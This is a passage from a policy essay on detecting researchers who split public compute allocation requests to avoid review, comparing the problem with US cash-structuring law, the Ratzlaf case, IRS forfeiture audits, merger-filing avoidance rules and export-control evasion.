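Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, showed how detailed these records can be. Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, measures the activity of its graphics processors every ten seconds. The measurements don't identify the job, but the scheduler records which machines each job used and when. The researchers matched these records to the measurements and described 75,703 jobs from a single month. They wanted to help users and operators run the machine more efficiently and were not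 looking for split requests.

Splitting work into several jobs is normal on such a machine. Perlmutter stops every job after 48 hours, so a 50,000-GPU-hour training run on 64 GPUs would take at least 17 jobs, each continuing from where the last one stopped. A program that treated a sequence of jobs as suspicious would flag almost everyone who trains a large model. The program should instead add up each project's jobs and look for links between projects.

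A public program already has a total for each project, so it largely doesn't need the sorting algorithm, which a cloud company uses to decide which jobs to add up. Recognizing training would not help much, because many researchers have permission to train models. If 90% of Perlmutter's jobs were not training and Rahman and Tajdari's error rate applied to whole jobs, their classifier would mislabel about 2,100 jobs a month. Even correct labels would not show whether two projects were working on the same model.

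The program could use a classifier to check whether applicants are doing the work they described. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that companies ask customers to declare what a large job is for and compare the answer with measurements of the job. A public program already has the applicant's description of the work. If a PI received time for a climate simulation and the job seems to be training a language model, staff would have a good reason to ask about it.

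File records may be more useful for finding related projects. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) contains file-system logs and records of processor and memory use from an academic cluster, and one of its purposes is to help identify policy violations. Suppose the Ohio and Iowa groups use the same cluster. If Iowa's job reads a large file that Ohio's training job wrote, Iowa may be continuing to train Ohio's model. If both only read someone else's public model, their projects are probably separate. A center could check which jobs wrote and read a file without opening it.

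This evidence is weaker if the groups use different clusters, because staff at each center see only a large file leaving or arriving, which is common in research. It also becomes available only after Ohio has used its compute. At ACCESS, however, staff could check the logs before releasing the second half of Ohio's credits, when they could still ask the two groups to apply together for the rest.

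### How large a public allocation is

Seferis and Fist's thresholds are far too high for most public programs. EuroHPC JU's 50,000-GPU-hour limit for smaller projects allows about 7 × 10^22 operations on H100s. The table compares this with larger and smaller amounts.

| Amount of compute | Operations | Equivalent 50,000-hour allocations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | About 1 |
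| Seferis and Fist's threshold for sorting jobs | 10^24 | 14 |
| Marin's largest model | 2.5 × 10^24 | 35 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 140 |
| Threshold in the revoked US order | 10^26 | 1,400 |

A startup that split a request into three or four allocations would be far below even the sorting threshold. So would a single job on a large public machine. Perlmutter has 7,168 graphics processors. Even if they were as fast as H100s, a job that used all of them for the full 48 hours would perform only about 5 × 10^23 operations.

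Marin is an open research project that trains language models in public. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the project's largest model uses 23 billion parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives the total in the table. The model shows how large open research has become, but because a foundation donated the compute, it doesn't show how much a public program would provide.

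Some public projects are much larger than the 50,000-hour limit. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in the EU. A project that large should already go through the most demanding review, so a limit of 10^24 might help a program identify work that also needs a safety review, but it would not help find applicants who split requests to avoid the panel.

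To detect split requests, the program needs a limit close to its own tiers, such as 50,000 GPU-hours or 1.5 million credits. It can apply this limit to the total for related projects over 12 months, but it shouldn't convert the limit to a rate. Spread evenly over a year, 50,000 GPU-hours is fewer than six GPUs running at a time. A rate limit that low would flag anyone who used a single eight-GPU machine for an afternoon.

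A rate limit also works best when people are in a hurry, and academic researchers often aren't. This matters less for a fairness rule, because a laboratory that spreads its work over several years takes less machine time from others each year.

INTELLECT-1 is far behind the frontier, but it shows that training with little communication is already practical at the size of a public allocation. Two groups could therefore train one model on different clusters while exchanging fairly little data. A public program can't rely on network traffic to detect this, so it would still depend mostly on what applicants declare.

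### Privacy of usage logs

Usage logs are less sensitive than code or data, but they can still show when a laboratory is working, how large its experiments are and sometimes what kind of calculations it does. A rival could learn from them that a group had started training a large model, months before the group published anything. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that some technical measurements could also reveal details of a customer's data.

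More detailed measurements carry more risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who worked out a model's design from chips' physical signals, and others who reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings reveal much less, and a public program has no good reason to collect more detailed readings just to find split requests.

*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use such measurements. It also suggests that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Under European privacy law, an organization needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. EuroHPC JU would therefore be wise to state in its calls that it may use job logs to look for related requests.

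Some newer processors can protect a job's code and data while letting the customer prove one fact about it, such as which dataset it used. In principle, Iowa could prove that its model did not start from Ohio's without showing the model to anyone. But *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that such methods still need testing in practice, and for most academic projects a short conversation would be easier.

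A public program can also limit how much its staff see. To compare two programs' awards, the NSF needs each project's total and description, but not its job logs. Staff could start with the totals and descriptions and open the file records only when they have another reason to think two projects are related, such as a shared investigator and similar abstracts. In Osei's laboratory, staff would first ask the students about their work, and would check the projects for shared model files only if the answers left them in doubt.

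## The crime of structuring and how it has been enforced

To convict a customer of structuring, prosecutors have to prove that the customer split the cash to avoid a reporting form. Congress created the offense in 1986, and people have argued ever since about what a customer must know to be guilty and whether the government should take lawful money from someone who only avoided the form.

### What section 5324 forbids

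The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which lawyers cite as 31 U.S.C. 5324, covers three acts. Each is a crime only if the person acts "for the purpose of evading" a reporting or recordkeeping requirement. John, who sold his truck for $15,000 in cash, could commit any of them:

- **Causing a bank not to file a report it owes.** John persuades a teller to ignore his deposit.
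- **Causing a bank to file a false or incomplete report.** John deposits the money under a friend's name.
- **Structuring a transaction, or helping someone else to.** John deposits $7,500 on Monday and $7,500 on Tuesday so that the bank won't report him.

Structuring is a crime even if the attempt fails. If John makes both deposits on Monday, the bank will still file a currency transaction report (CTR), but he has committed the offense by trying to prevent it. Investigators call this "imperfect" structuring. A friend who knows John's purpose and carries one of the deposits for him commits the same offense.

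Section 5324 also covers people who split cash payments to car dealers and other businesses, or cash they carry across the border. It applies to temporary local orders too, such as the one that set a $1,000 threshold near the Mexican border.

The offense covers lawful money because its purpose is to ensure that banks file reports, which they must do whether or not the cash is lawful. If prosecutors had to prove that the cash came from drugs, they would already need the information that the reports are meant to help them find.

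Transactions can count as structuring even if they take place on different days and don't exceed $10,000 at any one bank. Banks already have to add up a customer's cash transactions within a single day, so a law that covered only transactions over $10,000 at one bank on one day would miss most of the people who avoid a report by splitting.

Whether splitting a transaction is a crime depends on the total. A Senate committee explained in 1986 that a person who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500 commits no offense, because a single transaction of $2,000 would not be reportable. Justice Harry Blackmun quoted this explanation in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on structuring.

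The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine, or both. It rises to ten years, with double the usual maximum fine, if the person breaks another federal law at the same time or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Structuring alone can make up that pattern, according to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury inspector general who audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A shopkeeper who deliberately splits $19,000 into two deposits every week would pass $100,000 in the sixth week. The government may also seize the money involved.

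### Identical deposits, different purposes

Suppose Maria and Paul each have $18,000 in cash, and each buys a $9,000 cashier's check on Monday and another on Tuesday. Maria does it so that the bank won't file a report. Paul does it because his insurance doesn't cover him if he carries more than $10,000. Only Maria has committed a felony, even though the bank's records look the same for both. The Senate committee used almost the same example, and added that a person who made these transactions for any reason other than avoiding the report would not be liable.

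The offense depends on whether someone meant to avoid the report, not on why. Maria may be afraid that a burglar will learn about her savings from the bank's paperwork, which is a sympathetic motive, but she still means to avoid the report. Paul would have split the money even if banks filed no reports, whereas Maria would not have. The statute doesn't state this as a test, but it is one way to tell the two apart.

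The IRS's *Structuring* (2025), a manual section for examiners of money transmitters, check cashers and similar businesses, gives another innocent example. A customer wants to send $12,000, for which the usual fee is $100. The company is charging a special rate of $20 for each transfer below $4,500, so the customer sends three transfers of $4,000 and saves $40. The transfers look like structuring, but the customer split the money only to get the discount.

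### How investigators prove purpose

The manual warns examiners that accounting entries are not evidence of a structuring violation, so they have to find out why the person chose that pattern. The table combines evidence from the manual with evidence TIGTA found in IRS case files. Some of its innocent explanations are illustrations.

| Evidence | Why it suggests a purpose to evade | Possible innocent explanation |
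|---|---|---|
| Many transactions just below $10,000 | The person seems to know the threshold | An insurance limit on cash |
| More than $10,000 on hand, but smaller deposits | The person could have made one reportable deposit | The business needs cash to buy stock |
| Taking cash back after hearing about the form | The person knew of the report and acted to avoid it | The person decided to keep some cash for another use |
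| Several banks, branches or helpers | Splitting took effort and saved nothing else | The business has several locations |
| A voided sale, then a smaller one | Someone may have rewritten the sale to avoid a report | A clerk corrected a mistake |
| Earlier training or a past IRS examination | The person had learned the reporting rules | The person no longer remembered them |

The most direct evidence is often what the person says in an interview. Examiners ask about the business and the transactions first and about the Bank Secrecy Act last, because an early question about the law may put the person on guard. They ask open questions, such as what the person knows about currency transaction reports, who told them and when. The date matters because someone who learned of the rule in June can't have meant to evade it in May.

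IRS examiners pursue a business for structuring only if they establish four things: the business structured transactions to avoid a report, the people involved knew of the Bank Secrecy Act, they had no legitimate purpose, and the amounts were material. Section 5324 doesn't require material amounts, so the IRS requires somewhat more of its examiners than Congress requires of prosecutors. These examiners have no authority to examine the ordinary customers of a bank or money transmitter, so they pass evidence about customers to the IRS's criminal investigators or to FinCEN.

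### The gap before 1986

The Bank Secrecy Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from both banks and their customers, but the Treasury required them only from banks. If a customer kept every transaction small enough, neither the bank nor the customer had to report anything. Prosecutors tried to fill this gap with general laws against concealing facts from the government and against causing someone else to commit a crime.

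Appeals courts disagreed about whether prosecutors could charge customers with structuring under existing law. In 1983 one court upheld such a charge against a man who had bought about 21 cashier's checks, worth roughly $185,200 in all, under various names. In 1985 and 1986, three other decisions went against the government. Some judges concluded that the law put no duty on customers not to structure, and others that it covered only limited forms of structuring. These rulings made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money by splitting it, according to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a history in its manual for prosecutors. Congress responded with section 5324, which took effect in January 1987.

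### Ratzlaf v. United States

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It would not have to report a cashier's check, so it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also told him about the reporting rule. He then bought cashier's checks for $9,500 each, each from a different bank, and paid off $76,000 of the debt with them. He and his wife also tried to buy two checks at one bank, but canceled the purchase when they heard that the bank would file a report.

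Ratzlaf admitted splitting the cash to avoid the reports but argued that he was not guilty because he didn't know that splitting it was illegal. At the time, a general section of the Act set the penalties for a person "willfully violating" its rules. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove Ratzlaf knew about the law against structuring, and the jury convicted him.

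The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "willfully" had to require more than a purpose to evade, or Congress would have had no reason to include it. Appeals courts applying other parts of the Act had also read the word as requiring a purpose to disobey the law. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

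The government replied that nobody structures cash innocently. Ginsburg gave the example of a businesswoman who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks the reports might lead to a tax audit. Others might split their deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. People often arrange their affairs lawfully to stay under a threshold. In 1873 the Court had approved of paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent tax on larger checks.

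Blackmun's dissent rested on the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no defense. He argued that a person acts willfully if he knows about the bank's duty to report and deliberately defeats it, and that such a person can hardly be surprised that the government regulates cash. He thought the comparison with taxes was weak because Congress designs tax thresholds partly to influence behavior, whereas someone who evades a CTR deprives the government of all the information the rule was meant to provide. He predicted that the ruling would make most structuring cases difficult or impossible to prosecute.

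Ginsburg's examples show a problem of fair warning. A teller may tell a customer that the bank reports cash transactions above $10,000 without mentioning that it is illegal to stay below that amount to avoid the report. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell customers about the offense, but it withdrew the proposal the next year. FinCEN's later leaflet explains the offense, but banks don't have to hand it out.

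Blackmun's prediction was partly right in the short run. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because agents had not gathered evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. People already convicted asked courts to reopen their cases. The majority had suggested that juries could infer such knowledge from a defendant's conduct. Agents might have learned to collect the necessary evidence, but Congress changed the law within nine months.

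### What prosecutors have to prove now

On September 23, 1994, Congress gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which leaves out the word "willfully". The Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* states that prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements. TIGTA, citing later court decisions, divides this into three elements:

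1. The person structured transactions.
2. The person knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000.
3. The person intended to evade that requirement.

The third element implies the second, because a person cannot intend to evade a rule they do not know about. In a criminal trial, the government must prove all three beyond a reasonable doubt. It does not have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from a crime.

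Ginsburg's businesswoman can therefore probably be convicted today, even if she pays all her taxes and has never heard of section 5324. Blackmun doubted that the offense would cover her if she had legitimate business reasons for her frequent deposits, but in Ginsburg's example she made them to keep the reports from reaching the tax authorities.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

For much of the 2010s, the IRS enforced the offense largely through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property involved in a crime without convicting its owner. An agent first persuades a judge that there is probable cause, or a reasonable basis, to believe that someone structured the money. If the owner contests the forfeiture, the government only has to prove that structuring more likely than not occurred, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

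TIGTA counted the civil seizures in which structuring was the main legal basis.

| Fiscal year | Investigations with seizures | Amount seized |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 241 | $41.0 million |
| 2013 | 227 | $51.6 million |
| 2014 | 171 | $31.8 million |
| 2015 | 22 | $6.2 million |

To find out where this money came from, TIGTA's auditors randomly sampled 306 of 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 through 2014. They dropped five that did not fit the audit, then read the warrants, interview records and court papers for the rest. In 23 cases they could not determine the source of the money. In 252 of the other 278, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or served any illegal activity besides structuring. Of these 252 cases, 210 involved businesses such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

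The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

The finding is fairly robust, because the sample covered about 70% of the investigations. Even if all 23 unclear cases had involved criminal money, the lawful share would be 84%. But the auditors may have counted some tax evaders as lawful, since they found evidence of a civil tax audit in only five of the 301 cases. In interviews, 39 owners said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government. The 91% also applies only to seizures based mainly on structuring. Many drug dealers who split their cash probably lost it under money laundering laws instead, so the figure does not show what share of all structurers had lawful incomes.

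Agents usually seized the money before they asked the owner about it. Of 235 warrant applications and similar documents that TIGTA examined, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 40% included interviews with bank employees, but only six drew on an interview with the owner. In 29% of the 235 documents, the owner had made transactions above $10,000 as well, which suggests that these owners did not always try to avoid reports. The IRS said it often seized first so that owners could not move the money.

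TIGTA obtained records of interviews with 229 owners. In 54 of them, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance limit or the need for cash to buy stock, but the auditors found signs that agents had considered it in only 11 of those. TIGTA also counted wanting to avoid the "hassle" of filling out forms as a reasonable explanation, though legally that sounds closer to an admission that the owner split the cash to avoid the report. Agents told only five of the owners about their rights, such as the right to remain silent, before questioning them.

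The outcomes were inconsistent. A car dealership denied structuring and said it routinely deposited less than $10,000 as a business practice. The government seized about $262,000 and returned none of it. In another case from the same field office, a gun dealer had apparently structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. The government seized $500,000 from him and returned $450,000.

Few owners fought their cases to the end. In at least 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a settlement. Only one owner with lawful money took her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. State and local agencies also had a financial interest in seizures, because those that helped with a case could receive up to 80% of the forfeited money. They got $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from the seizures in the table.

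### The 2014 policy and the 2019 law

On October 17, 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money in structuring cases where the money came from a legal source, unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. A week later, the *New York Times* reported on people who had lost money to seizures without being charged. In March 2015, the Department of Justice announced a similar policy for federal prosecutors (*Attorney General Restricts Use of Asset Forfeiture in Structuring Offenses*). Seizures had already been falling, but they fell much faster after the IRS changed its policy.

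In 2016 the IRS wrote to people who might have a claim to money it had taken since late 2009 and invited them to ask for it back. Fort (2018) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation, Internal Revenue Service* that the IRS sent more than 1,800 letters about 691 cases and received 464 petitions. The IRS could decide 208 of the petitions itself. It granted 174 and returned about $9.9 million. The Justice Department had to decide the other 256, and the IRS recommended granting 194. TIGTA had worried that some owners would not apply because they were reluctant to deal with the government again, and had urged the IRS to return the money in the lawful cases it had identified without requiring owners to apply.

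A later administration could have reversed the IRS policy, so Congress put a similar limit into law. Section 1201 of the *Taxpayer First Act*, which President Trump signed in July 2019, allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds probable cause to believe that someone structured it and that one of those two conditions applies.

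The 2019 law did not change the offense. Prosecutors can still charge a shopkeeper with a felony for splitting deposits of lawful, taxed income to avoid reports, though the IRS cannot use this kind of seizure against her. A tax evader can still lose money he structured to hide his income. The seizure limit applies only to the IRS, so other agencies are bound mainly by Justice Department policy.

### The government's case and its critics'

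If structuring were legal, anyone could avoid a CTR by splitting a cash transaction across two trips to the bank. Investigators alerted by a suspicious activity report (SAR) would have to prove some other crime before they could charge anyone. According to JD Supra, IRS Commissioner John Koskinen told Congress that criminals often arrange their cash transactions to stay below $10,000.

Richard Weber, who ran the IRS's criminal division, defended the seizures on similar grounds. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, he told TIGTA that his agents had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal money. TIGTA agreed that the seizures were permissible, but pointed out that the IRS's manual described forfeiture as a tool to "disrupt and dismantle criminal enterprises".

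The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented several owners, objects more strongly. Its *Trump Signs Bill to Protect Small-Business Owners from IRS Seizures* (2019) states that the IRS took cash from ordinary people simply because they often deposited or withdrew less than $10,000. The firm also criticizes civil forfeiture for letting the IRS keep the money without filing criminal charges.

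TIGTA's interviews support only part of this. Agents did rely mostly on the pattern of transactions when they seized the money, but 141 of the 229 owners later said both that they knew large transactions required some kind of form and that they had deliberately stayed under $10,000. Many of them had probably committed the offense as Congress wrote it, but the number is uncertain because Paul, with his insurance limit, could truthfully have said the same two things.

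The critics have a better argument against the seizures than against the offense. A reporting rule needs some protection against splitting, but a business that structures lawful income deprives the government of only a routine form, and it could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars for doing so. When owners conceded structuring and asked for some of their money back, the IRS's own formula started with a penalty of 10% of the structured amount. Across TIGTA's sample, the government kept about half of what it had seized.

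### How often prosecutors bring charges

Convictions for structuring now seem to be rare. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research center at Syracuse University, compiles federal court data. As of July 2026, TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* listed four convictions under section 5324 so far that fiscal year, with about two months left.

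TRAC's monthly tables are also consistent with a low number of structuring cases. *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2025* lists one new case with structuring as the lead charge and 17 with money laundering. *Convictions for June 2025*, which covers cases referred by the IRS, shows at most two convictions for structuring and 14 for wire fraud. For comparison, the IRS's criminal division reported 1,611 convictions of all kinds in fiscal 2025 (IRS).

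These tables count each case once, under its lead charge, and the yearly figure probably does too. If a drug dealer is charged with both money laundering and structuring, and money laundering is the lead charge, the case is not counted as structuring. The monthly tables also list structuring under a different section of the U.S. Code, so a count based only on section 5324 may miss some cases. The number of defendants convicted of structuring is therefore higher than four, though TRAC's figures don't show by how much.

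Even a number many times higher would be tiny compared with the roughly 1.25 million SARs that listed structuring in fiscal 2025. Many of those reports concern innocent customers, but someone who splits cash transactions and commits no other crime is still probably very unlikely to be convicted.

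## Whether splitting compute requests should be punished

When someone splits a request for computing time, the program's responses can range from combining the requests to referring the case to prosecutors. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe, as they would apply to ACCESS.

| Response | What happens to the applicant | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the requests | Faces the review that fits the total | No |
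| Reduce or refuse the award | Gets less machine time, or none | No |
| Suspend access | Can't compute for a while | No |
| Bar the applicant or institution | Gets no new awards for years | Not for a ban from ACCESS alone |
| Civil penalty | Pays a fine | Probably, for splitting itself |
| Prosecution | Risks a fine or prison | Yes for splitting itself, no for lying about it |

### What ACCESS can do already

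ACCESS already tells close collaborators to file one request, so its staff probably need no new authority to merge two related requests. ACCESS would have to put any detailed definition of related requests in its allocation policies, which the NSF approves.

Merging split requests suits an honest mistake, but it hardly deters a PI who splits on purpose. If staff catch her, she only has to write the longer proposal that she should have written at the start, and otherwise she avoids writing it, so she loses little by trying.

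ACCESS can also give the applicant less computing time. Its review panel may cut an award over serious concerns about the research plan, and the centers that run the machines may decline to exchange credits for time on them. In its lower tiers, ACCESS at first releases at most half of the credits, so staff who discover a split midway can hold back the rest until the applicants explain. Argonne National Laboratory's *Allocation Request Policy* similarly warns that incomplete or inaccurate information can delay a decision or lead to a smaller award.

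Suspension is another possible penalty. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which users must accept each year, lets ACCESS, the computing centers and a project's own PI "regulate, suspend or terminate" a user's access. The policy doesn't mention splitting, but it forbids users to circumvent administrative controls, and a limit on request size seems to be one. It also allows each person only one ACCESS ID, which stops a researcher from applying twice under different accounts.

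The policy doesn't specify how long a suspension lasts or how a user can contest one. ACCESS gives PIs four weeks to appeal a panel's decision to reduce an award, and it could offer a similar appeal to people it suspends. It could also publish a scale of sanctions. The University of Mary Washington, a public university in Virginia, has one for employees who split orders on their purchasing cards. Under its *SPCC Non-Compliances & Consequences*, they lose the card for 30 days the first time, 60 days the second time and permanently the third. A compute program that copied this should probably let running jobs finish, because stopping them wastes machine time.

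A longer ban is harder to apply fairly. ACCESS can turn down a principal investigator's future requests, but a ban covering every federal program would require the government's separate debarment procedure. Barring a whole university would also cut off researchers who had nothing to do with the split. A university-wide ban makes sense only if the university took part, for example if its research office advised laboratories to split their requests.

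### Lies and silence

A PI who lies on a request may already be committing a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a false statement on a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction carries up to five years in prison, the same maximum as the basic structuring offense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, or deliberately avoided finding out, and knew that making it was unlawful. The statement must also be material, meaning it could have influenced the decision, whether or not it did.

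A PI who lies to ACCESS can probably be prosecuted under section 1001, even though ACCESS is not a federal agency. Several courts have applied the statute to false statements made to state, local or private bodies about matters involving federal money. In one case, a defendant sent false payroll reports to a state agency in charge of a federally funded highway. The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia has read the statute more narrowly for lies told to private companies with federal contracts, so a PI's location could matter.

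Omissions are much harder to prosecute than false statements. Suppose the Ohio group accurately describes the first half of a training run, the Iowa group accurately describes the second half, and neither mentions the other. Because both forms are true, prosecutors would have to rely on the part of section 1001 that covers concealment. *Concealment*, an archived section of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, says concealment can include leaving out information that an application form requires. But the government must prove that the applicant had a duty to disclose the information at the time, and some courts have also asked for proof of active steps to hide it.

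The law firm MoloLamken notes that the trial court in the prosecution of Gregory Craig, a Washington lawyer, emphasized that criminal concealment requires a clear legal duty to disclose. ACCESS's advice that close collaborators "should" file together may not create such a duty. Courts don't always agree on when one exists. Orrick's *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) compares Craig's case with an earlier one against a man named Safavian. Both men argued that they had dealt with the government voluntarily and owed it no further facts. The courts found a duty to disclose in Craig's case but not in Safavian's, though Craig was later acquitted.

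A program could avoid most of this uncertainty by putting a question on every form:

> Do you know of any other current or pending request, to any public program, that will help train the same model or that needs unpublished results from this project? If so, list it.

The question requires applicants to disclose their plans. If Ohio answers "no" while planning to hand its model to Iowa, it has made a false statement, and prosecutors no longer need to argue concealment. The answer is material because it can determine which tier the request belongs in. The form should also warn that a knowingly false answer may be a crime, which is fairer to applicants and makes it easier to prove that they knew.

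The program has to ask before it makes a decision that depends on the answer. Feng Tao, a professor at the University of Kansas, hid his relationship with a Chinese university from his employer while doing research funded by two federal agencies. A jury convicted him of making a false statement on an internal university form, but the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, found the evidence insufficient because the government couldn't show that his answer mattered to any funding decision. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-University of Kansas Professor Wins False Statement Appeal* (2024) reported that both agencies had funded the relevant proposals before he filled in the form, and that the university never applied for more money afterwards.

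ACCESS could therefore ask once when a PI applies and again in the progress report, before it releases the second half of the credits. The second question would also catch plans that change. If Ohio and Iowa agree on a handover in the third month, Ohio's original "no" was true, and without a second question Ohio would have no clear duty to correct its answer. In export-control law, BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the regulations that covers violations, imposes a continuing duty on anyone who makes a statement to the government to report any material change to it immediately.

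### Three rules against avoidance

Outside banking, the government has several ways to stop people from rearranging transactions to avoid a requirement. Three of them differ from the structuring offense in ways that are useful for handling compute requests.

| Rule | Trigger | Mental state | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing | An official breaks a large purchase into small ones | Doing it "merely to" use simpler procedures or avoid a requirement | None in the rule itself, but the official's agency may impose discipline |
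| Merger filing | Companies use a device to avoid or delay a filing they owe | Purpose of avoiding the filing requirement | Agencies ignore the device, and the companies may owe a daily civil penalty |
| Export controls | Any transaction or other action | Intent to evade the export rules | Civil penalty or loss of export privileges, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations |

The purchasing rule applies to the government's own buyers, who can use simpler procedures for small purchases and so have a reason to split one big purchase into several. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2025) forbids such splitting. In October 2025, the threshold for the smallest purchases rose from $10,000 to $15,000, and the threshold for simplified procedures rose from $250,000 to $350,000, according to a notice from the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which manages the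 government's purchase cards.

The word "merely" seems to allow an official to buy in stages for another real reason, such as not knowing in March what the office will need in September. *Simplified Acquisition Procedures* (2025), the law firm Schwabe's markup of a government rewrite of the regulation, shows that the rewrite shortens the ban but keeps that word. GSA's *Misuse/Abuse and Fraud*, a training page for cardholders, lists split transactions as misuse, with consequences ranging from counseling and a reprimand to dismissal and prosecution. An employer can impose most of these without going to court, much as ACCESS can suspend a user.

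The merger rule comes closest to what a compute program needs. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait for an antitrust review before closing them. The minimum size for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). If companies use an arrangement to avoid filing, 16 CFR 801.90 requires the agencies to disregard it and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". Under a similar rule, compute program staff would treat two requests for halves of the same project as one.

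In 2016 Toshiba wanted to be paid for its medical subsidiary before its fiscal year ended, which left no time for an antitrust review. It sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to take control later. Nominally, neither sale required an antitrust filing. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department treated the whole arrangement as a sale to Canon, and Toshiba and Canon each paid $2.5 million to settle.

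Toshiba had a respectable reason to hurry, but FTC staff explained that this was no defense. They ask whether the benefit a company sought from a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's did, because it got its money early only by skipping the waiting period. A company that chose a structure for an unrelated tax benefit would pass the test, even if the structure happened to delay a filing. By the same test, a PI who splits one training run to meet a conference deadline is avoiding review, however good the paper, because she gains time only by skipping the panel's review.

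Wanting to avoid a review does not by itself violate the merger rule. A company may buy shares worth less than the threshold for that reason, because the deal really is that small. Similarly, a PI who trims her project to 1.5 million credits to stay in the Discover tier would not be in violation. ACCESS encourages researchers to fit their work within a tier.

Companies that fail to file can owe up to $53,088 a day, according to Orrick's *HSR Filing Thresholds, Filing Fees and Penalties to Increase for 2026* (2026), so a violation lasting 100 days could cost $5.3 million. Such penalties discourage companies from taking the risk, whereas merging split requests would not by itself discourage a PI from splitting them. However, fines this large would be far too high for a university laboratory.

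HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, shows how the rule can apply when people use helpers. In the late 1980s, some investors had an investment bank buy shares for them to keep their own holdings below the filing threshold, then $15 million. The government argued that the bank was only their agent and counted its shares as theirs. One of the investors, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000. A colleague who files a compute request for a project he has no part in acts much as the bank did.

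The law firm HSF Kramer concedes that nobody has found a clear line between avoidance and legitimate planning. In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the technology of a rival, Groq, and hired many of its key staff. The companies made no merger filing, and two senators suggested that they had structured the deal to avoid one. HSF Kramer thinks the merger-filing rule against avoidance, 801.90, doesn't apply, because the license and the hiring were real and Groq stayed in business. Either way, the rule works better against disguised deals than against deals that fall outside the law's definitions. A rule against splitting compute requests would be similarly hard to apply to two groups that train separate models and decide months later to merge them.

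Export controls go further. The evasion clause, 15 CFR 764.2(h), covers any action taken "with intent to evade" the regulations, and other clauses cover attempts, conspiracies and people who help, so BIS doesn't have to wait for an evasion to succeed. The evasion clause probably already forbids one kind of compute structuring. For example, an exporter and a data center operator who planned to serve Chinese companies with 1,500 H100s might put 750 in each of two buildings to keep each below the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760. They might then conceal that the buildings share workloads. They would need a license because the buildings are linked, and they would also be liable for trying to evade the rule.

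Under the regulations, a company that reports its own violations may be treated more leniently, and it can report minor ones in a short quarterly summary. A compute program could easily do something similar by not penalizing a PI who corrects her list of related requests before staff find the mistake.

### Would a new crime help?

One argument for making it a crime to split compute requests is that a program's own sanctions have no effect elsewhere. A PI suspended by ACCESS could still seek compute from the NAIRR pilot, a European program or a commercial cloud company. A criminal record would stay with her wherever she went, and the threat of one might deter her from splitting a request. The NSF could partly fix this by sharing suspensions between the two US programs, but it can't tell a European program whom to refuse.

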